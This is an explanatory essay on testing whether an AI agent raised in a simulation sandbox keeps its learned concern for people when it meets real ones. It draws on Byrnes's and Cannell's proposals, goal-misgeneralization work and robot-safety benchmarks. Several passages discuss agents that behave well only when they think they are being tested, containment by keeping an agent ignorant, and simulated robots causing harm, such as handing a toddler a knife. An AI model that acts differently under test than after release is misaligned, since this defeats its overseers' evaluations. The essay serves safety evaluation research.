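# Testing whether value representations learned in simulation respond to real-world counterparts

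## Raising an agent in simulation, and what a test before release must show

A simulation sandbox is a virtual world in which developers can train an artificial agent and observe its behavior without giving it contact with real people, real machines or the internet. Some proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can) would raise the agent in such a world from the start. There it would learn what a person is and what harm is, and come to want to prevent harm to people. The developers would release it only once they judged those values sound.

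The persons in the sandbox are software, however, and the agent's values are of little use unless they extend to the living people it meets afterwards. Checking this requires examining the agent's network as well as its behaviour. A representation is a pattern of activity in the network that stands for something, such as a dog or a doorway. A value representation stands for something the agent is moved to seek, protect or avoid, and it fires when it becomes active enough to affect a readout or an action. The domain of an input is its source, here either the simulation or the real world. The real counterpart of a simulated villager is a living person. A transfer test presents real cases to an agent that learned from simulated ones and checks for the same response. The obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, which is the differences in appearance, physics and behaviour between a simulation and the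 world it imitates, and the loss of performance they cause.

Suppose an agent grows up in a simulated village. One day a villager falls off a roof and lies bleeding in the road. The agent's representation of an injured villager activates, and the agent stops what it was doing and helps. Its developers then show it a real injured person.

### A learning part and a steering part

The idea of raising an agent this way draws on a theory of how brains acquire values. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), part of a long series on brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its early outputs are random and become useful through experience. It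 builds a world model, a huge store of patterns in sensory input and patterns among those patterns. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine its wiring. It contains the innate reactions, such as hunger and pain, and sends the Learning Subsystem the rewards that shape what the animal comes to want.

Connecting the innate circuits to the world model is hard because the world model is an unlabelled data structure, and the circuits have to react to the right entries in it. No gene can specify which neurons will represent an injured neighbour, because none do at birth, and where the concept forms depends on the animal's later experience. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

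His answer relies on what he calls thought assessors. A thought assessor is a small predictor that takes in whatever is active in the world model and sends a score down a fixed line to the steering part. The steering part, which has crude senses of its own, trains the assessor by correcting it. Suppose an animal is hit in the stomach. The steering part triggers a cringe and sends the assessor for cringing a signal that its score should have been high for whatever had just been active in the world model. The assessor adjusts its connections, and after enough of these corrections it gives a high score when the animal merely expects a blow. Because the genes fixed the meaning of each line in advance, the steering part can use the scores without having to interpret the world model.

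So far the animal cringes only at harm to itself. But the pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" shares some of its activity with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so the assessor should also give a weaker but nonzero score when the animal watches somebody else get punched. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. He distinguishes it from kindness, since the same signal could feed envy or schadenfreude, depending on which innate circuit receives it.

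If engineers built the village agent this way, its helpfulness would depend on a learned pattern for an injured villager and on an assessor that had learned to respond to that pattern. A real injured person would produce a somewhat different pattern. The assessor's score might be nearly as high as before if the two patterns overlapped a lot, or too low to trigger any action if they overlapped little, and nobody can work out the amount of overlap from the design alone.

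The theory is contested. Byrnes himself writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would probably accept most of it, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory favorably, but its writer had proposed a related idea in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. The dispute matters less for AI than it might, because engineers could build a two-part system whether or not evolution did. They would have to write the steering part themselves, and Byrnes considers what to put in it an open problem.

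### Simboxes and proxy matching

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed a way to search for a design that works, using sandboxes he calls simboxes. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most elaborate would be a complete world, usually a fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Agents grow up in it, learn, cooperate and compete. Panels of human judges score how far each agent acts as the others would want it to, and can also inspect its thoughts. The agents never see the scores. In the most elaborate version, one agent eventually wins supreme power and must either give up its own life to bring back and empower all the others, or keep the power at their expense.

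Cannell expects any such agent to start out selfish, because it cannot learn without a drive towards empowerment, roughly the ability to control its own future. Altruism has to take over later. The agent will have learned to predict what others want, because it needs to predict their behaviour. The basic plan is for the designers to connect those predictions to the part of the agent that scores outcomes. Finding the circuits that make the predictions is an engineering version of Byrnes's grounding problem. It is hard because the circuits could form anywhere among billions of neurons, and they do not exist until some unknown point in the agent's development.

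Cannell thinks evolution solved it by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching:

1. An innate circuit encodes a crude version of a concept.
2. The learning part, starting from nothing, develops circuits of its own, and at some stage one of them begins to fire on the same occasions as the crude one.
3. The correlation identifies the learned circuit as the match, and the innate circuit connects to it.
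4. The learned circuit goes on improving, and the innate reaction gets the benefit.

His example is the newborn's face detector, which he describes as little more than a detector for smiley faces. It responds to real faces more reliably than to anything else a baby sees, which is enough to find the much better face detector that the cortex later develops. The method can fail when early experience differs too much from what evolution allowed for, as when a hatchling imprints on the wrong object.

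An AI designer might not have to write the crude circuit by hand. Cannell suggests training some early agents in a simulated world, using debugging tools to find the circuits that came to represent what other agents want, pruning them, and installing the result as the innate proxy in later agents. But if the village agent's proxy were made this way, both the proxy and the learned concept would come from the same simulated world, so their agreement would not be evidence that either one responds to a living person.

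Cannell argues that a simbox's exact physics matter little, because intelligent agents learn whatever physics they find. He also sees the difference from reality as a protection. An agent from a cartoon world, he writes, "would only be able to see a cartoon reality", and it would find our world as unbelievable as we would find one with four dimensions of space. This argument has some merit for containment, but it raises a problem for values. An agent that cannot accept our world as real may not accept us as people either, so the values it learned in simulation may not extend to us.

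The gap may also be wider than the cartoon suggests. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele and colleagues examine the use of virtual humans to learn about real ones. This would require the virtual humans' control structures, environments, histories of experience and evolution, and social and cultural settings to correspond to those of real humans, and they judge claims of such correspondence indefensible at present. They are criticizing a research method, not a plan for safe AI, but the same requirements apply to an agent raised in simulation. A villager who looks photorealistic might still suffer, complain and recover in ways no human does, and an agent could learn its concept of injury from that behavior.

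The best reply on Cannell's side is that an agent able to recognise agency of any kind would treat a real person as one more case. Cannell wants to build such agents, and he argues that humans extend their concern to many kinds of creature because the brain's mechanisms for recognising other agents are simple and general. This seems plausible to a degree, but general mechanisms also misfire. Cannell himself cites people's anger at inanimate objects as a sign of proxy matching. An agent built this way might miss fewer real people but waste more of its concern on things that are not people.

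The relevance of the transfer test also depends on what the developers release. Simboxes chiefly test designs. Cannell estimates in a footnote that simboxing adds one final training run outside the box, or possibly less if developers can reuse what a simulated agent has learned. If they train a new agent, it forms its concept of a person from real data, and the sandbox results apply to it only through the shared design. If they reuse what the simulated agent learned, as with the village agent, the released agent keeps the concept it formed in the village, so the transfer test applies to it directly.

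### Four outcomes

Everyone hopes that the representation will transfer, so that when the village agent sees the real injured person, the representation fires because the agent recognises an injured person, and the agent stops and helps.

The representation may also fire without leading the agent to help, because the agent thinks helping has no point in that kind of scene. This is a gated value, which affects action only when the agent believes the situation meets some condition, such as being real. An agent from a cartoon village might mistake the strange new images for a dream. It would be worse if the value affected action during the test but not after release, because the agent would then pass it.

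The representation may also fire for a superficial reason, which we can call a surface match. For example, if injuries in the village always came with bright red pixels and little else did, the representation might have come to track red. The agent would then help a person who was visibly bleeding, but it would also respond to spilled red paint and fail to help someone with internal bleeding.

The last possible result is silence, where the representation does not fire at all. On Byrnes's model, this could happen in two ways. The world model might fail to recognise the figure in the road as a person. Or it might recognise her as an injured person, and even predict what she will do next, while an assessor that has learned only from villagers returns a score near zero, leaving the agent unmoved.

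Telling these apart takes a combination of tests. Watching how the agent responds to one injured person is not enough, because it would help under transfer or surface match and would not under gating or silence. The table gives the expected result of each test, assuming that a gated agent initially believes the scene is unreal.

| Outcome | Real injured person | Spilled red paint | Value representation, read from inside | Injured person, once the agent takes the scene to be real |
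|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Helps | Ignores it | Active | Helps |
| Gated value | Walks on | Ignores it | Active | Helps |
| Surface match | Helps | Tries to help | Active | Helps |
| Silence | Walks on | Ignores it | Inactive | Walks on |

Developers can run the paint test by observing behaviour alone, but they have to guess which surface feature to vary, and red is only the most obvious candidate. Telling a gated value from silence requires either looking inside the agent or having a way to change what it takes the scene to be. To look inside, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal activity, or use representational similarity analysis, which compares two sets of internal states by the pattern of distances within each. Either tool has to be applied to the right part of the agent, because a probe that finds "injured person"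 in the world model would give a positive reading even for the agent that recognises the woman in the road and is unmoved.

The column for the real injured person is hard to test because developers won't injure anyone for a test. They will use a photograph, a recording, a dummy or a staged scene instead. An agent that walks past a photograph of an accident has done nothing wrong. If it helps real people and ignores pictures of them, its value is gated as it should be, but a test with photographs can't distinguish it from an agent that would ignore everybody. Even if an agent gave the transfer answer in every column, it would remain an open philosophical question whether its concept is about people or about something that has so far always accompanied them.

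### Learning after the test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how language models are usually updated. Developers collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then deploy it, and the model does not learn while people are using it. A test result therefore stays valid until the next update. A brain-like agent would keep learning after release by the same process as before, so a test would describe only its state at the time of testing.

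Byrnes's sketch of a small child getting used to a stranger suggests how quickly an assessor could change. He offers it as practice with the model and does not insist that it happens in humans. At the first meeting, the assessors predict nothing in particular, and an innate circuit that has detected an adult triggers fear. By the second, the assessors themselves predict fear, but the stranger stays, plays and does no harm. The innate circuit settles down, and the assessors are corrected. By the third, the child expects to have fun. A tester who visited on only one of those days would be confident but wrong about how the child responds to that adult.

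Freezing the assessors after a successful test would not help much. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the learned representations keep shifting as the agent learns, so an assessor that isn't updated to match slowly loses accuracy. Cannell expects an agent's alignment scores to fluctuate as it grows, especially early on, so he wants many evaluations.

Release is probably the largest shift. A commenter on *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* asked what happens when a system from a world without computers enters one that has programming, and thought we would not learn much about this from the earlier tests. The village agent would meet thousands of real people and eventually find evidence that the villagers were software. It might then care less about villagers, care less about everyone, or decide that real people were what mattered all along. The developers cannot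 predict which from a test they ran before that discovery.

The transfer test also needs real data, which weakens the agent's isolation. Cannell's containment depends on the agents' ignorance. They lack even the concept of a computer, and he would withhold humanity's accumulated knowledge from any agent that has not passed its tests. A single photograph of a street accident would show an agent cars, printed signs and clothes that no villager in the simulation wears. A more thorough test would use more such material and reveal more about the real world.

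Developers could show the material to a copy of the agent and then archive the copy. The original would learn nothing from the test, although a capable copy would itself need to be contained. But the copy would see the real world for perhaps an hour, while the original would keep learning from it for years after release, so someone would have to repeat the test at intervals to keep the result current. Byrnes raises this problem for any safety plan that relies on reading an agent's internals: developers might have to keep pausing the agent to reanalyse its world model and desires, and a more careless firm that let its own agent run at full speed could overtake them.

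## Behavioural tests: does the agent act the same way on real cases?

A behavioural transfer test needs more than one real scene. If the village agent stops its cart in front of an injured man lying in a real road, it may have stopped because he is injured or because it has never seen asphalt. To tell which, the tester needs a second real scene that is the same except that nobody is injured.

In a matched-scene test, the tester builds a harmful and a harmless version of each scene, both in simulation and in reality. In the harmful version, a man has fallen off a ladder and cannot get up. In the harmless version, the same man in the same clothes lies in the same spot to repair the underside of a cart. The ladder, the cart, the bystanders and the light stay the same. The tester counts how often the agent stops in each version and checks whether harm changes its behaviour as much in reality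 as in simulation.

Roboticists have some of the tools for this. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a framework for specifying robot tests, defines a task as a scene, an instruction, one or more scoring rubrics, a time budget and a number of trials. The scene may be physical or simulated, so a tester could write nearly the same specification for both. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends systematically varying the position and number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera angle. It cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position cut robots' success rates by 30–50%. Someone testing values has to apply the same changes to harmful and harmless scenes. Otherwise, if the harmful real scenes happened to be darker, an agent that slows down in the dark would seem to care about injuries.

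Good harmless versions of harmful cases are hard to write, because harm often depends on facts outside the picture. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs one image with several contexts. Grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table is fine for a construction robot ordered to demolish a wooden structure, but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Because the image is the same, an agent that relies only on visual cues can't get both cases right.

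### A worked example

Suppose testers run 100 scenes of each kind and get the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Domain | Agent stops, harmful version | Agent stops, harmless version | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Real world | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In real scenes, the agent stops 60% of the time when someone is hurt and 40% of the time when nobody is. Harm therefore adds only 20 points to the stopping rate, less than a quarter of its effect in simulation. The other 40 points are probably a reaction to unfamiliar surroundings, so the rate in harmful scenes could fall as the agent gets used to them. Without the harmless scenes for comparison, a tester would see only a fall from 95% in simulation to 60% and might conclude that most of the value had transferred.

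The 20-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points with 100 independent scenes in each cell. With 20 scenes in each cell, the margin would be about 30 points, so the testers could not rule out that harm had no effect.

Two agents that each stop in 60% of harmful scenes can also behave very differently. One might be slightly more likely to stop in every harmful scene. The other might always stop when it sees blood, and otherwise stop 40% of the time whether or not anyone is hurt. Its total would be 60% if a third of the harmful scenes contained visible blood. An agent with a gated value could also reach 60% if it took only a third of the scenes to be real. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that two robots with the same success rate can differ a lot in robustness, and that some of their failures matter much more than others.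 The testers should therefore report results by type of injury and type of scene as well as in total.

### How well simulation predicts reality

Roboticists have long compared simulated and real performance for a more practical reason, which is that simulated tests are much cheaper. Their standard measure is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced. Testers score several agents in both domains and calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores:

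$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s score in simulation, $y_i$ is its score in reality, and the bars mark averages. A value near 1 means agents that do better in simulation also do better in reality, while a value near 0 means the simulated scores don't predict the real ones.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and imported the scans into Habitat, a simulator used that year for a public navigation competition. Nine agents trained in simulation drove between the same points in the room and in its copy, for a total of 810 runs. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates varied widely on the real robot, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The correlation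 was 0.603 for a second score that also rewards short paths.

When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, while the real robot stopped on contact. The agents had learned to exploit this by pushing into walls and sliding around corners, which the simulator scored as a straight path through the wall. The researchers then searched over two settings of the test simulator, sliding and motor noise. With sliding off and no noise, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, although the agents had not changed.

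These figures probably make the corrected simulator look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose its settings to fit the same nine agents. But sliding has an obvious physical explanation, which makes the improvement more believable than one from tuning alone. Oddly, agents trained with sliding on did not all do worse in reality. Among the agents with only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding had the best real-world path score (0.61, against 0.33 and 0.44), though it was also trained without motor noise.

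Later work repeated the pattern with robot arms and other tasks. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between real results and those from an existing simulated benchmark, meaning that better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations that matched the real set-up. By 2026, the best simulators predicted real results well for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, measured against 752 real picking tasks, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things.

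A high correlation is less reassuring about values, because it compares agents with each other, while developers have to decide whether to release one particular agent. Suppose three agents help injured villagers in 99%, 95% and 90% of simulated scenes and help real people in 59%, 55% and 50%. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every agent ignores at least four real people in ten. Aljalbout and colleagues use a separate term, the performance gap, for the difference between one agent's expected scores in simulation and in reality. For the village agent, the corresponding figure is the drop in the effect of harm, 70 points in the worked example. The robots in these correlation studies were also moving around boxes, picking things up or opening drawers, and nobody has shown that a simulator that predicts grasping also predicts concern for people.

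### Replaying real actions

A low correlation does not identify what is wrong with the simulator. Offline replay error helps with part of that. Engineers take the log of a real run, feed the same actions into the simulator without letting the agent react, and measure how far the two histories drift apart:

$$\text{replay error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\rVert^2$$

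Here $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a robot pushes a cup, which moves to 1, 2 and 3 centimetres in reality and to 1, 3 and 5 centimetres in the replay. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 4, so the error is their mean, about 1.7 square centimetres. The cup moves farther in the replay, probably because the simulated table is too slippery.

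The method needs no new real trials, which is useful when trials are dangerous. But it measures the simulator and doesn't show what the agent cares about. It also works badly when a person is in the scene, because the person in the log was reacting to the robot, while a simulated villager follows its own rules. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually reduce people to simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a robot may learn to exploit the inaccuracies. This would repeat the sliding problem with worse consequences. For example, if simulated villagers always got up once the agent came close, the agent could learn to walk up to injured people and do nothing else.

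### Dangerous scenes in generated video

Testers can also use a simulation to predict what a real robot would do in scenes too dangerous to set up. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, did this at Google DeepMind with Veo, a video-generation model. They trained it further on robot data so that, given a picture of a scene and a planned series of movements, it generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. For eight seconds, the robot's control software reacts to the generated pictures as it would to real ones, and people then judge whether it succeeded.

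The researchers checked Veo's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of the control software and five tasks for a two-armed robot. On familiar scenes, Veo ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. They also edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, and built real copies of the edited scenes. For the best version of the software, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86.

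They also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures mistakes in the predicted order. For each condition, it takes the wrongly ordered pair with the largest difference in real success rates, then averages those differences. The result was 0.06, so these differences averaged about six percentage points.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes that contained a hazard and some ambiguity about what the user wanted. A second model kept only scenes that nobody could judge from the picture or the request alone. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

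This is good evidence that generated video can reveal real dangers. It is weaker evidence that a robot which behaves well in the video is safe, because the researchers confirmed examples of predicted failures but don't report how often the simulator missed real ones. They also list limits, including objects that appear from nowhere when the gripper touches something small. The robot's software had learned from human operators controlling real robots, so its concepts came from the real world. The village agent has to apply concepts it learned in simulation to the real world. Veo could help its developers by generating realistic accidents, but they would still need separate evidence that the agent responds to realistic video as it would to the real scene.

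### Judging harm from hospital records

Developers could still choose unrealistic accidents to simulate, since few of them know how people usually get hurt. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks address this by using hospital injury reports. For the first version, Sermanet and colleagues turned reports into short situations and asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. One situation describes a school custodian who has just mopped the hallway before the students change classes and can either put up warning signs or leave without them.

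*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the method with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. It draws on a US injury surveillance system that collects about half a million reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. In one case, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict how much a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk. Five people answered the questions for each scenario, and the researchers dropped those with too much disagreement between the five, leaving 319 text scenarios and 287 short videos.

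The three strongest models tested in September 2025 named the right type of risk in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would make the person safer or less safe, with the best scoring 74%. In video, accuracy at recognising risk was 27 points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, and part of the gap may be due to differences in how the text and video scenarios were filtered. Still, a model that recognises a danger from a description may fail to recognise it in video.

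ASIMOV-2.0 is based on real injuries, but Veo generated its videos too. The model also only answers questions about them and never has to act. On Byrnes's account, a correct answer would show that the world model contains the danger, but not whether any assessor responds to it.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched-scene test of action. It gave five current Claude models the same six everyday situations in two forms, as a written description and as a simulated robot to control. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With a robot to control, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate does not estimate how often models would fail in everyday use. They also attribute much of the trouble to models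 misunderstanding their surroundings, which suggests that many of the failures were failures of perception. These are just as dangerous for a toddler as failures of values, but they need a different remedy. Because the robots were simulated, nobody knows yet whether the gap between written answers and actions would be smaller or larger with real ones.

Results from real robot arms are not encouraging either. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. We cannot tell from these counts how many of the other 278 trials ended in the hazardous act, since a robot can also fail through clumsiness.

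ASIMOV-Agentic, the 2026 successor to ASIMOV-2.0, tests decisions rather than answers to questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent controlling a robot refuses tasks that break its operating limits, triggers a protective stop when a person is too close, holds the robot back from tasks it is likely to fail, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear. In November the company added a benchmark for resistance to manipulative prompts, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports DeepMind's claim that its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model is better at noticing a nearby person and halting until the area is clear. This is useful, but a robot that halts for anyone nearby may be responding to closeness alone. A matched test would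 need one nearby person who is in danger and one who is not.

### Cues that always occurred together

Sometimes an agent behaves perfectly throughout training because two different goals would have produced the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent runs from left to right past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level instead of collecting it as its designers intended.

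Testing on the original levels could not have revealed this, because reaching the coin and reaching the end always took the same actions. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Moving the coin also works as a test, because an agent whose goal is the coin will then take a different path from one whose goal is the end of the level.

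In the village, an injury might always come with blood, a cry and a crowd of neighbours. The developers could add injuries without blood, cries from children at play, crowds around a juggler and people injured alone. Ten cues that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations. The developers do not need all of these, but varying the cues one at a time is not enough, because the agent might have learned to respond to blood or a cry, whichever comes first.

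This method cannot separate being a person from being simulated, because every person the agent has met was simulated. "Help people" and "help simulated people" lead to the same action in every scene the developers can build inside the village, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did in CoinRun.

Robotics often uses domain randomisation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as training across a wide range of simulated textures, lighting, physics and delays. If the simulated worlds vary enough, the real one may look like one more variation. They credit the method with some of the field's biggest successes, including quadruped walking and drone racing at the level of human champions. It would probably help the village agent recognise real people too. But it covers only the features that engineers thought to vary, and a real person may differ from all the villagers in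 some other feature. Mixing real cases into training would separate the cues properly, but the agent would no longer be isolated, and the developers would need other real cases for the test.

### Stand-ins for people at risk

The real-world half of a matched-scene test has to use stand-ins for people at risk, such as the props in the Veo study. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) treats evaluation without real-world risk as an open problem and notes that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail outside the laboratory.

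Each stand-in for a real accident lacks something different. An actor in a staged accident is a real person with a fake injury. A weighted dummy that falls off a roof is really damaged but is not a person. Footage of an actual accident shows a real person with a real injury, but the agent can do nothing to help. If the agent responded to all three and ignored a harmless version of each, testers could rule out many superficial explanations, such as that it responds only to overacting. They still would not have tested the combination that matters, a living person who is really hurt and whom the agent could help.

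Failures are harder to interpret because they can have several causes. An agent may ignore a stand-in because the stand-in is not a person in need, or it may recognise a staged accident as a test and behave differently for that reason. It may also fail to detect the person, since detectors trained on rendered people may miss real ones.

Testers have a better option for harm that the agent itself might cause. They could let it plan movements near a real person while separate hardware blocks its commands before they reach the motors, and then check whether the blocked movement would have hit anyone. This tests a real decision about a real person, at least until the agent notices that its arm is not moving. The method does not work for the man in the road, because he has to be injured before the agent arrives.

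### No failures in 300 trials

Even if the developers solve all of these problems and the agent responds correctly in every one of 300 real trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

The calculation is short. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

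$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials the limit is 3/300, or 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many injured people the agent will meet. If its copies came across 10,000 of them, a 1% failure rate would leave about 100 without help. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. Each real run in Kadian and colleagues' experiment took about six minutes. At that speed, 30,000 trials would take 3,000 hours, or more than a year of eight-hour days. Setting up a staged accident surely takes longer than sending a small robot across a room.

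The trials also have to be independent and similar to the situations the agent will meet after release. If the 300 trials are 30 scenes repeated ten times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scene, the developers have effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is closer to 10%. If actors play all the injured people, the trials don't establish the limit for people who are really injured.

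Simulated trials could partly compensate for a shortage of real ones. Yang and colleagues propose using a robot's success rate in simulation to estimate the probability that its real success rate exceeds some threshold. They have not yet measured how well this works. To make such an estimate for the village agent, the developers would need to know how often concern for people in simulation goes with concern for people in reality, and they could learn that only from the kind of real trials they were trying to avoid.

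## Person detectors trained on rendered people and tested on photographs

Computer-vision researchers have spent a decade measuring how well software trained on computer-generated images works on photographs. Their results cover only the first step of the village agent's response, recognising the figure in the road as a person.

The software is an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Nobody has to label the rendered training images by hand, because the program that draws the scene already has the position of every person in it. Researchers then run the trained detector, unchanged, on real street images in which human annotators have marked the pedestrians. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the marked box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

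Average precision (AP) scores a detector from 0 to 1. As the tester lowers the confidence a box needs to count, the detector finds a larger share of the real people (its recall). AP is the share of boxes that are correct (its precision), averaged over every level of recall. Suppose an image contains two people, and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Its precision is 1 when it has found the first person and 2/3 when it has found both, so its AP is the average of the two, about 0.83.

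### From game cars to game crowds

In an early success with cars, *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) trained detectors on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 video game images, and trained the same network on 2,975 real street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. All the detectors were tested on 7,481 photographs from another dataset, KITTI. With enough game images, the game-trained detector outperformed the one trained on photographs, though it needed many times more images.

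Five years later, Fabbri and colleagues did the same for pedestrians in *MOTSynth* (2021). They used the game Grand Theft Auto V to render 1.38 million frames containing 40.8 million marked people. They varied the clothes, bags, hair and beards of the game's 579 pedestrian models to create more than 9,500 distinct individuals, and filmed them by day and night in nine kinds of weather. They trained four detectors on these frames and, for comparison, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They tested the detectors on two sets of real pedestrian videos, MOT17 and the much more crowded MOT20.

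| Detector | MOT17, trained on photographs | MOT17, trained on the game | MOT20, trained on photographs | MOT20, trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| CenterNet | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The game-trained version did better in every comparison. Part of its advantage may come from subject matter, since the game frames and the test videos both show busy streets, while COCO covers a wide range of subjects. On the official MOT20 test, however, the game-trained Faster R-CNN scored 0.62, rising to 0.72 after further training on real MOT20 footage, while the best specialised detectors scored about 0.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that their game scenes were not crowded enough.

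A more serious problem with applying this result to a sealed simulation is that all of these networks, like those in *Driving in the Matrix*, started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of real photographs. They had learned to process real images before they saw any game pedestrians. The village agent would have no earlier training on real images.

### Where the gap stands now

The best recent results come from a harder task, estimating the three-dimensional position of a person's body from video. In *BEDLAM2.0*, Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025) rendered eight million frames of synthetic people and retrained two leading methods on these and an earlier synthetic set. The retrained versions were more accurate than the published ones, which had also learned from real footage. On one set of real videos, a standard measure of error in joint positions fell from 216.5 to 193.7 millimetres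 for PromptHMR and from 276.5 to 273.1 for GVHMR.

These synthetic people, however, get their movements from motion-capture recordings of real people, and the researchers matched their body shapes to a survey of real bodies. A simulated villager whose limbs follow an animator's rules would be less useful for training a detector.

At the other extreme, *UnrealEvent* (Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) trained a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The detector scored an AP of 0.888 on synthetic pedestrians and 0.059 on real ones, missing about nine in ten. Most of this initial drop was probably due to differences between the simulated and real cameras and scenes, rather than to a lack of variety in the training data. Every synthetic pedestrian was the same body model with the same default appearance, but the detector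 did almost as badly on vehicles, which came in six models, falling from 0.991 to 0.074.

After further training on 2,436 real images, the detector recovered to 0.606 for vehicles but only 0.356 for pedestrians. Schoovaerts and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of variety from using a single body model. This is plausible, although an earlier detector trained on real event data also did much worse on pedestrians than on vehicles. A detector trained from scratch on the same real images did just as well, so the synthetic training added no measurable benefit.

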